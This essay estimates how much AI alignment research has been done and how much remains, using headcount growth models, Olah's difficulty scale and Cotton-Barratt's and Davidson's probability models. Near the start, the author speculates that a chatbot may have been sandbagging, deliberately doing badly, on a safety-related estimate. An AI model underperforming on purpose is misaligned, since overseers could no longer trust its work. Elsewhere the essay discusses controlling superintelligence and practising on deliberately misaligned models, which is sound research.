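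The estimates are not very consistent with each other. A wider definition has to include at least as much work as a narrow one, yet three of the wide estimates start below the narrow one. ChatGPT's second try does not overlap with Claude's second try at the same task. The author found no clear reason for this, except that the chatbots differed mainly in how far they scaled up McAleese's numbers. The gap was so large that the author wondered whether one of them was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) because the task concerned AI safety.

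The middle value depends heavily on ChatGPT's two web-research estimates. Without them, the same procedure gives a range of about 3,600 to 13,800 and a middle value near 7,000.

The rule that past effort equals N0/k, the current headcount divided by the continuous growth rate, gives an independent check. A technical workforce of 600 growing at 21% a year implies 600/0.191, or about 3,150 researcher-years. McAleese's full count of 1,100 people, with growth of 25%, implies about 4,900 person-years.

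McAleese's list can also be used to estimate the total directly, by multiplying each organisation's staff by its age. Assuming constant staff, this gives about 2,900 researcher-years for the technical organisations by 2025, close to the rule's 3,150. Assuming straight-line growth from one person gives only about 1,600. The assumption about past hiring thus affects the total almost as much as it affects the growth rate. An organisation that now employs 40 people may have employed five for most of its life, in which case assuming constant staff overstates its total by decades of work.

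The same direct sum, assuming constant staff, gives about 2,400 researcher-years for the non-technical organisations, bringing the total to about 5,300. That total is within Claude Opus's narrow range of 5,000 to 7,500, which looks much too high for technical work alone. Opus may have included governance and advocacy, or it may have guessed high.

The rule also works in reverse. Multiplying an estimate of past effort by k gives the number of people who should be working now:

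| Past effort, in researcher-years | Headcount now, at 20% growth |
|---|---|
| 3,600 | about 660 |
| 10,000 | about 1,800 |
| 27,000 | about 4,900 |

The bottom of the essay's range matches McAleese's count of technical people. The middle value would require three times as many technical people as he found in 2025, and faster growth would widen that gap. If the field grew 33% a year and had done 10,000 researcher-years of work, it would have about 2,850 people today. The top of the range is possible only if the field is defined as broadly as 80,000 Hours defines it.

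For technical work, 3,000 to 6,000 researcher-years fits the headcounts better than 10,000. The lower figure applies if McAleese's list is nearly complete. The upper one applies if the list misses as many people as it includes, because a workforce that had grown 21% a year to 1,200 would have done about 6,300 researcher-years. If organisations were much smaller in their early years than the constant-staff rule implies, even 3,000 is too high. The standard example's 5,500 is towards the top of this range.

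The headcount and the estimate of past research have to use the same definition of the field. Combining the essay's 10,000 researcher-years with McAleese's 600 researchers implies that the field grew by only about 6% a year, which contradicts every measure of growth above. It would also distort the completion date, because past work would be counted under a broader definition than the current workforce.

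## How much research might alignment need?

The completion-date formula needs an effort target, which has no known value. One common starting point is a diagram that Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted on Twitter. Its horizontal axis shows five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The diagram's curves show how likely different groups think each level is.

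The axis has no units, and readers disagree about what it measures. In the comments on the forum essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, one reader suggests person-hours as a crude but fair label. Another thinks that in a steam-engine world, today's training and testing methods, or others about as hard to develop, keep working up to superintelligence. Of these two interpretations, only person-hours gives a target for research effort.

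Alignment may also become harder as AI improves. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands Olah's easy, intermediate and impossible cases into ten levels, and suggests that a more capable model may need better alignment methods than its predecessor did. Any estimate of how much research is needed therefore has to specify the kind of system, and most of the estimates below are for the first superintelligence.

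The right policy depends on how hard alignment is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that clear evidence of an Apollo-sized problem would justify far more funding, since Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's money. Clear evidence that alignment is more like P versus NP, or impossible, would make a pause in AI development the only rational course. *Understanding how hard alignment is* suggests that, in the short term, finding out how hard the problem is may matter more than working on it directly.

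### Olah's scale in person-years

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates how much work each of the middle three levels represents. Its author asked the chatbot Claude Opus for Fermi estimates of the work people had put into each, then added some of their own judgements.

| Level | Total work, in person-years | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine (safety work only) | 15,000 to 30,000 | Claude Opus |
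| Apollo (all the rocketry that led to it) | 3.3 to 3.7 million | Claude Opus |
| P versus NP | 6,000 to 60,000 | Claude Opus for the work so far, the author for the fraction done |

For steam engines, the author counted only safety work, because early engines ran fairly well but often exploded. The chatbot's estimate covers 1700 to 1900 and has four parts:

| Steam-engine safety work | Person-years |
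|---|---|
| Early inventors | 100 to 300 |
| The science of thermodynamics | 500 to 1,200 |
| Safety research and engineering codes | 2,000 to 8,000 |
| Boiler inspectors | 10,000 to 20,000 |

These add up to between 12,600 and 29,500 person-years, so the published minimum of 15,000 is a little high. The largest item, estimated at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, is also the least reliable. A note beside it lists 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which would come to at least 22,500 person-years. The estimate makes sense only if there were far fewer inspectors in the early decades.

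Without boiler inspection, which was not research, the steam-engine total is only 2,600 to 9,500 person-years. Technical alignment research has already had about 3,000 to 6,000. The nearest equivalent to boiler inspection in AI may be testing each new model before release and monitoring how it behaves in use. "A steam-engine problem" could mean a few thousand researcher-years or 30,000, depending largely on whether such routine work counts.

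For rocketry, the author could not separate safety from the rest of the engineering, so the estimate includes everything from the first theory in 1903 to the end of Apollo in 1972. NASA's programmes from 1958 onwards account for about 97% of it. The pioneers before 1945 needed only 250 to 350 person-years, and the German V-2 programme needed 3,000 to 5,250. Part of the gap between the steam and rocketry levels arises because the steam estimate counts only safety work.

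The P versus NP figure is the least certain. Claude Opus estimated that mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on the question in the 55 years since Stephen Cook posed it. The author then guessed, "very arbitrarily", what share of the total work needed this was, and the published total corresponds to a share between 10% and 50%. The main evidence of progress is that mathematicians have ruled out three approaches. The estimate also assumes that people will do the remaining work, which is less certain now that AI systems have solved other long-open problems.

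P versus NP is further along Olah's scale than Apollo, but by this estimate it needs less than a fiftieth as much work. The author concludes that, beyond Apollo, the scale measures how little money and extra people help. Few mathematicians are able and willing to work on P versus NP, and hiring 400,000 engineers would not help. The completion-date formula assumes that a larger workforce finishes sooner, so it suits problems like Apollo much better than problems like P versus NP.

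### Steam engines and rockets after the same amount of work

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* then examines how far steam-engine safety and rocketry had come when each had received as much effort as alignment has so far. It estimates past alignment work at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, so the comparison point in each field is a range of dates.

| Person-years of work | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
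|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | about 1870 | about 1945 |
| 10,000 | 1880 to 1890 | about 1950 |
| 27,000 | 1895 to after 1900 | about 1954 |

By 1870, engineers had good safety valves, physicists knew the first two laws of thermodynamics, and boiler inspections were about a decade old. Between 75% and 88% of the work still lay ahead, but people could see roughly what it would involve. The author thinks an optimist could just about describe alignment the same way, though many researchers would disagree. The essay describes steam safety as "close to done" after 10,000 person-years of work, but by its own totals the work was only between a third and two thirds complete at that point.

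Rocketry had much further to go. In 1945 a V-2 could carry a warhead 200 miles. In 1954 the American army's Redstone missile flew about as far, and most informed observers would have put a Moon landing decades or generations away. Even 27,000 person-years of work on rocketry was less than 1% of what Apollo would take.

The author judges alignment to be less advanced than steam safety was at the same point, but more advanced than rocketry was. Alignment would then need more work than steam safety and less than rocketry, unless it depends on a fundamental new idea. This is a judgement about how mature a field feels, and part of the argument for it is weak. The author places alignment ahead of 1954 rocketry partly because stock market investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control human-level AI, when nothing comparable was happening for rockets. Those bets may show how much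 investors want AI, but they are weak evidence of how far alignment research has come.

### The estimate that alignment is 10% to 20% done

The author also directly estimates that about 10% of the necessary alignment research has been done, or perhaps 20% excluding the laborious, less conceptual work that AI might take over. The essay calls this estimate a gut feeling. It didn't come from a chatbot or from the person-year figures.

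A long review of progress since 2022, when researchers still worried mostly about AI in general, argues that some of those worries apply much less to language models, which learn human concepts and much about human values from their training text. It also credits the field with real advances, including models that researchers deliberately misalign to practise detecting and correcting the faults. The author is "rather certain" that alignment is not yet 40% done, and expects it to have a long final stage, as steam safety and Apollo did, in which many people work painstakingly to reduce the chance of failure to an acceptable level.

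We can convert the fraction of alignment research completed into the effort still needed if we estimate past effort. If the field has done S researcher-years of work and is a fraction f of the way to solving alignment, S(1 − f)/f researcher-years remain.

| Past effort, S | Work remaining if 20% done | Work remaining if 10% done |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 researcher-years | 12,000 | 27,000 |
| 5,500 (standard example) | 22,000 | 49,500 |
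| 10,000 | 40,000 | 90,000 |

All six figures lie between the two targets in the standard example. A field that has done 5,500 researcher-years of work is 35% done if it needs 10,000 more, and 5% done if it needs 100,000 more. Anyone who shares the author's gut feeling should therefore consider 10,000 optimistic and 100,000 pessimistic. The lower figures are also consistent with alignment being no larger a problem than steam-engine safety, so the author's claim that alignment is harder depends on the higher estimates of past work.

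A reader of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* objected that a person-year achieves more in the 2020s than it did in the 1800s, because research spreads faster, tools are better and alignment experiments can be cheap. The author agreed, but replied that the 10% estimate already allows for this, as nearly all the progress behind it came in the last five years or so. That is a fair defence of the 10%, but the comparison with 1870 or 1945 still treats a year of a Victorian engineer's work as equal to a year of a modern programmer's.

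### Does the work so far count towards a solution?

If current methods mostly carry over to more capable systems, nearly all past work counts, the remaining work is similar, and a modest target is reasonable. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, on such a case. He writes that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, the problem is at the trivial or steam-engine level, and he does not expect them to fail. His claim is conditional, and he has also written a post arguing that alignment remains hard and unsolved.

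*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* supports the hopeful view by arguing that simple motives might work even on something much more intelligent than humans. People can understand well how hormones such as oxytocin motivate them and still feel no wish to escape. The author therefore doubts the common assumption that controlling a superintelligence would take methods too clever for it to understand, which humans could not invent. The evidence is mostly one person's experience of being human, and the author admits to a "vast and dangerous gap" between that and a tested method.

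*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes Hubinger's confidence. In 1769, after four years of work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which earlier steam engines hadn't needed because they pumped water. He is said to have crashed it into a wall. The essay argues that alignment methods could likewise work on one model and fail on the next for an easily corrected reason, but that the developers of a superintelligence might not have time to correct the problem. Developers might also skip the work to beat a competitor. The essay puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods do carry over.

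One commenter found this too pessimistic, arguing that each AI system is likely to be a larger version of the one before it, and that a new fault could appear at any step without being likely at every step. The disagreement matters for the effort target because work on weaker models counts only to the extent that its results hold for stronger ones. Even if they hold, reaching the target means only that a solution exists, and somebody still has to apply it.

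The opposing view is that the field lacks an essential idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) illustrates this with the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used sigmoids, complicated functions that passed training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers later switched to the ReLU, a much simpler function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and it worked far better. Yudkowsky thinks that alignment may have similarly simple and robust solutions, but that nobody knows them yet, so people will face the first superintelligence with the equivalent of sigmoids. He does not claim that the problem would be unsolvable if scientists had a hundred years to work on it.

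*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* identifies two beliefs behind the view that the field could double its cumulative effort and be hardly any closer to a solution. One is that much current work will not help to control superintelligence and may even create false confidence. The other is that success depends on some abstract advance that very few people, or none, are working on. If both are true, the number of researcher-years to date is almost useless for estimating what fraction of the necessary work is done.

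The number of researcher-years still needed could even be small. Woods and Ace write in a forum post that one of the field's new researchers might be a year away from the crucial insight. A commenter on their post doubts that a field's progress depends closely on how many people work in it. In principle, the formula would still apply to the people working on the missing idea, though nobody can identify them until one of them succeeds. If they had made up 2% of the standard example's field throughout its history, they would have done 110 of its 5,500 researcher-years of work.

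*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that alignment is unlikely to depend on a single missing idea. Safety engineers in most fields add one precaution after another and repair the faults they find, and the paper predicts that alignment will resemble nuclear or air safety more than cryptography, where one hard discovery can determine the outcome. But air safety also needed a theory of aerodynamics, so the paper does not rule out that alignment needs a missing theory too. Counting researchers can't show whether it does. A better test is whether methods developed for one generation of models keep working on the next without new ideas, although passing it repeatedly would not prove that they will work on a superintelligence.

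### Would a few thousand people be enough?

McAleese, who counted the field's researchers, has suggested a rough answer in numbers of people. A reader had compared his total of 1,100 with the 690,900 full-time equivalents in UK green jobs in 2023, to show how small the field was. McAleese replied that the impression depends heavily on the comparison chosen, since Apollo took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took only Newton. He then picked some recent technical projects with specific goals and used ChatGPT to estimate how many people had worked on them. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on major technical problems.

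Comparing the size of a workforce with an effort target requires knowing how long people will work. Three thousand people working for ten years would do 30,000 researcher-years, which is within the range that the 10% to 20% estimate implies. The examples are also biased, because well-known successes are easier to list than problems that a few thousand people worked on for years and failed to solve.

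Another reader accepted that a few thousand people might be enough, but thought it much worse to have too few than too many. If the field prepares for 10,000 researcher-years and the problem needs 100,000, AI developers may build a superintelligence before most of the work is done. If the field makes the opposite mistake, it wastes money and some people's careers. This is a good reason to plan for more research than will most likely be needed, although it isn't evidence of how much will be needed.

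### Spreading belief over orders of magnitude

Estimates so far range from a few thousand researcher-years to several million. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to reason about such problems without choosing a single estimate. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, a question about prime numbers.

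He assumes that each problem has a difficulty D and is solved once people have put D units of effort into it, with no partial solution before then. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test of this ignorance, he suggests that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000, should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

A simple way to represent this is to spread belief evenly over the logarithm of D, between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance that the problem is solved by the time total effort reaches z is then

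chance of success by z = ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

Doubling z adds ln 2 to the numerator of this fraction, so each doubling of cumulative effort raises the chance of success by the same amount, ln 2/ln(y/x), as long as z stays between x and y. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years raises the chance as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

For alignment, suppose the limits on D before any work began were 1,000 and 3.5 million researcher-years, with the upper limit taken from the rocketry estimate. Each tenfold range then has a 28% chance of containing D, which passes Cotton-Barratt's test, and each doubling has an 8.5% chance. The standard example's field has since done 5,500 researcher-years without solving the problem, so D must be larger. His rule for this case is to remove the part of the range already covered and spread the probability over the rest. The lower limit becomes 5,500, and each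 doubling now has a 10.7% chance of containing D.

| Further effort | Chance of success, upper limit 3.5 million | Chance of success, upper limit 350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,500 researcher-years (one doubling) | 11% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 46% | 71% |

The upper limit is a guess, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. The chance of success reaches one half at a total of about 139,000 researcher-years with the higher limit and about 44,000 with the lower one.

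At the higher limit, the next researcher-year has about a 1 in 36,000 chance of completing the solution. Each additional researcher-year has a smaller chance than the last, but a steadily growing field works more of them every year. These two effects cancel, so the chance of finishing is the same in every calendar year until effort reaches the upper limit. At 20% growth, that chance is nearly 3 percentage points a year, so the estimate is a long, even range of possible completion dates instead of a single date.

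The even spread is only an approximation, and Cotton-Barratt describes cases in which it fails. If a problem includes a predictable chore that takes 1,000 units of effort, no smaller amount can solve it. If people already know a slow method that takes 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at that point. Covid-19 vaccines are an example of the first case. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have solved the problem, because neither sum would pay for distribution to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. If alignment has a long final stage of painstaking work, as *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* predicts, the early doublings should get less than an equal share of the probability of success.

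The model also assumes that alignment is possible. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that it isn't should multiply every figure in the table by 0.8.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum has suggested much the same approach for alignment. The original post put the whole field's chance of averting disaster at 10% and divided that by the number of researchers to estimate each one's contribution. The commenter pointed out that an additional researcher adds less than the average, since 500 people would have much more than half the chance of 1,000. The commenter proposed spreading the chance of success over doublings of cumulative, quality-adjusted effort instead, and thought each doubling might remove 5% to 10% of the remaining risk. At those rates, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, would still leave 35% to 60% of the risk.

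Another commenter replied that nobody can determine the true curve, which could have bends or stretches where returns increase. For example, someone might believe that Olah is a hundred times better than any other alignment researcher and still could not solve the problem alone, but that a whole organisation like Anthropic could. On that view, small increases in effort achieve almost nothing, while a hundred times as much talent in the right combination might succeed.

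This is a sound objection to treating the curve as a law, but the model can accommodate much of it. Cotton-Barratt's D is a threshold, and the curve is smooth because we don't know where that threshold lies. Someone with reason to place it higher can raise the lower limit. If success requires at least 100 times today's cumulative effort, or 550,000 researcher-years, and the upper limit is still 3.5 million, the first six doublings add nothing. Once effort passes the lower limit, a doubling adds 37%.

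## When would the target be reached, and which assumptions move the date most?

The completion date depends on the headcount, the growth rate and the effort target. The table below keeps the headcount at the standard example's 1,000 and varies the other two. Its largest target, a million researcher-years, is a little under a third of the estimated effort behind all the rocketry that led to Apollo.

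| Annual growth | 10,000 researcher-years | 100,000 researcher-years | 1,000,000 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 10% | 7.0 years | 24.7 years | 47.9 years |
| 20% | 5.7 years | 16.2 years | 28.6 years |
| 50% | 4.0 years | 9.2 years | 14.8 years |
| 100% | 3.0 years | 6.1 years | 9.4 years |

Faster growth brings the date forward much more for large targets than for small ones. Raising growth from 10% to 20% a year saves 1.3 years on the smallest target, 8.5 on the middle one and 19.3 on the largest. A thousand people would complete the smallest target, 10,000 researcher-years, in a decade without any recruits, so recruits have only a few years in which to speed things up. For a target of just 1,000 researcher-years, raising growth from 10% to 100% would shorten the wait from about eleven and a half months to nine. The largest target, a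 million researcher-years, would take the same thousand people 1,000 years, so recruits must do nearly all of the work.

The size of the target also affects the date less when growth is fast. Making the target a hundred times as large delays the date by 41 years at 10% growth but by only 6.5 years at 100% growth. Reaching the larger target at 100% growth would require almost 700,000 researchers by the end, however, and the formula does not account for whether the field could find that many.

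### How much each input moves the date

One more researcher-year in the target delays completion by 1/N(T) years, where N(T) is the headcount at completion:

dT/dE = 1/(N0 + kE) = 1/N(T)

Any work added to the target is done last, when the field is at its largest. In the standard example, one more researcher-year takes about three hours if the target is 10,000 researcher-years and 27 minutes if it is 100,000. Another 1,000 researcher-years would take four months at the lower target and 19 days at the higher one.

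Estimates of the target, though, are usually wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed number of researcher-years. Doubling the target delays the date by less than one doubling time, which is 3.8 years at 20% growth. If the field has done E researcher-years by time T, its headcount one doubling time later is 2N(T). Effort equals the rise in headcount divided by k, so the total is then 2E + N0/k, which is more than 2E. Raising the target from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years adds 2.7 years, and raising it from 100,000 to 200,000 adds 3.7. Halving the starting headcount delays the date by the same amount as doubling the target.

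The effect of growth comes from differentiating T with respect to k:

dT/dk = −(1/k)·(T − E/N(T))

E/N(T) is the time the work would take if the field had its final headcount from the first day. The bracket is therefore the delay caused by starting small, and the time saved by faster growth is proportional to it. With a target of 100,000, the final workforce of about 19,200 would need 5.2 years, while the growing field needs 16.2, so the delay is 11 years. Dividing this by k gives 60. Raising growth from 20% to 21% raises k by 0.0083, so the field reaches the target 60 × 0.0083, or half a year, sooner.

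The same one-point increase in growth saves about five weeks on a target of 10,000 and a year on a target of a million. It also saves more time when growth is slow. For the 100,000 target, going from 10% to 11% saves 16 months, but going from 50% to 51% saves only 40 days. If there were 10% more researchers today and growth continued at the same rate, this target would be reached about half a year sooner, the same saving as going from 20% to 21%.

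Evidence on the real field suggests growth of between 21% and 38% a year and a technical headcount of between about 600 and 1,200. The next table varies one input at a time across its range and keeps the other at its standard value.

| Input varied | Target of 10,000 | Target of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 21% or 38% | 5.6 or 4.5 years | 15.7 or 10.9 years |
| Headcount of 600 or 1,200 | 7.7 or 5.1 years | 18.9 or 15.3 years |

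Uncertainty about headcount moves the date more than uncertainty about growth does for the small target, but less for the large one. The size of the target matters more than either, because at standard growth, reaching 100,000 researcher-years takes 10.5 years longer than reaching 10,000. If the target could be anywhere from 3,000 to 3.5 million researcher-years, the date could be anywhere from 2.4 to 35 years away, and knowing today's headcount exactly would hardly narrow that range.

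Some errors in the assumptions cancel out. For example, a broader definition of the field raises both the headcount and the amount of work required, and if both rise in the same proportion, the date doesn't change.

### The date from the fraction already done

Under steady growth there is a way to estimate the date without knowing either the headcount or the target. Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as headcount, so in T years it grows by a factor of e^(kT). A field that has done a fraction f of the total finishes when that factor equals 1/f. Solving for T gives

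T = ln(1/f)/k

This is another form of the completion-date formula. If past effort is N0/k and the remaining effort E is (1 − f)/f times that, then 1 + kE/N0 equals 1/f.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that alignment is 10% to 20% done. At 20% annual growth, the field needs 12.6 more years if it is 10% done and 8.8 if it is 20% done, a difference of one doubling time.

| Fraction done | 10% growth | 20% growth | 50% growth | 100% growth |
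|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.4 years | 16.4 years | 7.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 10% | 24.2 years | 12.6 years | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 20% | 16.9 years | 8.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 40% | 9.6 years | 5.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |

The essay expresses much more confidence that alignment is less than 40% done than that it is 10% done. The 40% limit alone rules out an early finish at the present pace, because even if alignment were 40% done, finishing would take five more years at 20% growth.

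The growth rate affects the date more than the choice between the author's two figures does. If the field is 10% done, it reaches the target in 12.1 years at 21% annual growth and in 7.1 years at 38%. The rule also assumes that past growth was steady, so the 50% and 100% columns apply to fields that have always grown that fast, not to a field that speeds up now.

The other weak point is f, which has to be the share of the effort completed, not the share of visible results. The author repeats an old joke that the first 80% of a project takes 80% of the time and the other 20% takes another 80%. If this were literally true of effort, the first 80% of the results would take only half of the work. A field with 10% of the results would then have done one sixteenth of the work, and at 20% growth would need 15.2 more years instead of 12.6.

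### Five years at 20%, 50% and 105%

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also works out how far the field could get in five years. Its author assumes that there may be 5 to 20 years left and would like the work finished within five.

At 20% annual growth, headcount and cumulative effort both rise by a factor of 1.2^5, or about 2.5, in five years. A field that is 10% done now would then be 25% done, and one that is 20% done would be 50% done. The second case excludes the laborious work, and AI systems would still have to do all of it under human supervision.

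The author then supposes that growth jumps to 50% a year immediately. Headcount rises 7.6-fold in five years, but cumulative effort rises only fourfold, which takes 10% to 40% and 20% to about 80%. A footnote attributes the gap to a "kink" in the curve, the point where growth changes. The arithmetic behind it is short. If growth has been steady at a continuous rate k0 and changes today to k1, cumulative effort after t years is a multiple of today's:

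S(t)/S = 1 + (k0/k1)·(e^(k1·t) − 1)

If annual growth rises from 20% to 50%, k0/k1 is 0.182/0.405, or 0.45. Over five years, the headcount increases by 6.6 times its starting value, and 0.45 times 6.6 is 3.0. Adding 1 for past work gives the fourfold total.

The ratio k0/k1 is less than one because a slow-growing field has already done more work relative to its current size. The standard example has done 5.5 years' worth of work at its present headcount. A field of the same size that had always grown 50% a year would have done only 2.5 years' worth, so new recruits would multiply its total much faster. The benefit arrives slowly, as the year-by-year figures for a field that starts 10% done show.

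| Years from now | Headcount at 20% | Done at 20% | Headcount at 50% | Done at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 12.0% | 1,500 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 1,440 | 14.4% | 2,250 | 15.6% |
| 3 | 1,728 | 17.3% | 3,375 | 20.7% |
| 4 | 2,074 | 20.7% | 5,063 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 2,488 | 24.9% | 7,594 | 39.6% |

A year of recruiting at two and a half times the old rate brings the field only a fifth of a percentage point closer to the target than the old rate would have. The gain is small because the recruits joined throughout the year and have worked, on average, for less than half of it. In the fifth year, the field adds eleven percentage points at the faster recruiting rate, compared with four at the old rate.

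If 10% of the work is done today, continued growth of 50% a year would finish it in 7.5 years, five years sooner than growth of 20% a year. To finish in five years, the field would have to grow about 105% a year, reaching 36 times its present headcount. If 20% of the work is already done, growth of 64% a year would be enough, and headcount would rise nearly twelvefold.

Whether such rates are realistic depends partly on how many people want to join the field. The author reports that MATS had 460 applicants for its summer 2023 programme and more than 1,220 a year later, and that applications to a similar programme, MARS, rose from 319 to 658 in the eleven months to December 2025. Kidd puts the growth in MATS applications at 40% to 70% a year, and believes applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, grow by 370%. Applicants add to the headcount only when someone pays them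 to work in the field. The author thinks money is the limit, and points out that some technology start-ups have grown 50% or even 100% a year for several years, with a lot of trouble and some waste. A company can grow that fast by hiring from others, but a whole field also has to train people or persuade them to change subject.

If the deadline is two years away, a field that is 10% done reaches 14% if its workforce grows 20% a year and 16% if it grows 50%, so faster recruitment hardly helps. If the deadline is ten years away, the same field reaches 62% at 20% growth but finishes early at 50%. At 50% growth, even a field that is only 5% done would finish in 9.3 years.

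### Turning an uncertain total into a yearly chance

All these dates assume a known total or a known fraction done. Under Cotton-Barratt's even spread, a steadily growing field has a constant yearly chance of finishing instead, and a short formula gives its size. Suppose that the total lies somewhere between one and M times the work done so far. Steady growth adds k to the logarithm of cumulative effort every year, and the whole range is ln M wide, so

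chance of finishing in any given year = k/ln M

If M is 1,000, the range in the standard example runs from 5,500 to 5.5 million researcher-years. Since ln M is then 6.9, the chance of reaching the target at 20% growth is 0.182/6.9, or 2.6% a year, which gives even odds after 19 years and certainty after 38. Reducing M to 100 raises the yearly chance to 4.0%, and increasing it to 10,000 lowers the chance to 2.0%. The result is therefore less sensitive to the guess about the upper limit than a single date is to the guess about the total.

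Doubling the growth rate from 10% to 20% nearly doubles the yearly chance, from 1.4% to 2.6%. But a jump in growth takes time to have an effect here too, because the chance depends on the percentage by which cumulative effort rises, and that percentage is still the same on the first day of faster recruitment.

| Time from now | Chance of having finished, steady 20% growth | Chance of having finished, 50% growth from now |
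|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 20% |
| 10 years | 26% | 47% |
| 15 years | 40% | 77% |

If alignment is exactly 10% done, growth of 105% a year would finish the work in five years by multiplying cumulative effort by ten. On this view, the same growth has only a one in three chance of finishing the work in that time, because ten is a third of the way from 1 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. The dates assume the 10% estimate is right, so the chances are more useful to someone who considers it one guess among many.

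Seen from today, each year has the same chance of producing a solution, but if ten years pass without one, the remaining range is narrower and the chance for the following year rises to 3.6%. It keeps rising as effort approaches the upper limit. This makes sense only for someone who is confident that the limit is right. Most people who watched a field fail for thirty years would conclude that the problem was harder than they had thought.

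### Davidson's trials

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had already used a model in which the chance of success falls with repeated failure. It estimated when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who learned each year only how much work people had put in and that they had not yet succeeded.

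Epoch AI, a research group, explains the model as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. The simplest version treats each calendar year as a trial and uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial after n failures at 1/(n + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 years without success, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

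Davidson rejected this result because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and people knew this before AI research began. He therefore added two inputs. One is the chance that the first trial succeeds, p, and the other, v, sets how firmly someone holds that initial estimate. The chance of success after n failures becomes

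1/(1/p + n/v)

He chose p = 1/300 for a calendar year and usually v = 1. This gives a 1 in 364 chance of success in the next year after 64 years of failure, and a 4% chance of success by 2036. He based the 1/300 on comparisons with other hard goals. For example, eleven ambitious aims that scientific and technical fields eventually reached took a median of 75 years, and well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any year. He considered all of these arguments fairly weak.

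For the version based on researcher-years, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the researcher-years so far. He derived this from a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology, A, rises at a rate of δ·N·A^φ. N is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how far past progress helps or hinders new progress. If φ is less than one, as studies of 20th-century research suggest, adding up the progress over time makes A proportional to a power of cumulative effort:

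A ∝ S^(1/(1 − φ))

A 1% rise in S then always produces the same percentage rise in A. If φ is 0.5, 1% more effort raises the level of technology by about 2%. The last step is to assume that each 1% rise in the level of technology has the same chance of producing AGI, which reflects the same ignorance as Cotton-Barratt's even spread.

A field that grows steadily therefore has the same number of trials every year, about 18 at 20% growth. Davidson considered counting each researcher-year as a trial but rejected this because, in an exponentially growing field, it would concentrate most of the probability in a short period. That would imply that people in 1956 could have known that success was much more likely after 50 years than after 30 or 70. The yearly chance of success also would not fall, even after a thousand years of failure.

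He set the chance of success for each of these trials so that the model would match the calendar-year version if AI research had grown 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. He put actual growth at 11%, based mainly on counts of published papers. That meant two and a half times as many trials a year, but the chance of AGI by 2036 only rose from 4% to 8%, because many of the additional trials had already failed. The chance would have been 3% with 3% growth and 11% with 21% growth.

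A third version, with trials based on the computing power used to train AI systems, gave 15%. Davidson gave the three versions equal initial weights and allowed a 10% initial probability that AGI is impossible. He estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

He did not apply the model to alignment, but his central inputs can be used for it, counting trials from 2001, when *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* starts its count. The result can be compared with the even spread and with a Pareto distribution, which Cotton-Barratt discusses as the natural choice for someone who knows only how much effort has already failed. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that one more unit of effort succeeds is α divided by the effort so far, where α sets how quickly the probability falls. Laplace's rule is nearly the same as a Pareto distribution with α =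 1.

| Belief about the total, with 20% growth | Chance of finishing next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1 | 17% | 84% |
| Even spread up to 1,000 times past effort | 2.6% | 26% |
| Davidson's central inputs | 1% | 10% |

The Pareto figures are too high for the same reason that Davidson rejected Laplace's rule. As Cotton-Barratt points out, the Pareto distribution also gives a real chance of success at any moment, even when researchers can see that they are not close. The other two estimates differ mainly in whether they assume an upper limit on the total. Davidson recommends an even logarithmic spread for anyone confident of such a limit, because his own distributions have long tails and cannot represent one. Nobody has a well-supported limit for alignment, which is a reason to treat 2.6% a year as optimistic.

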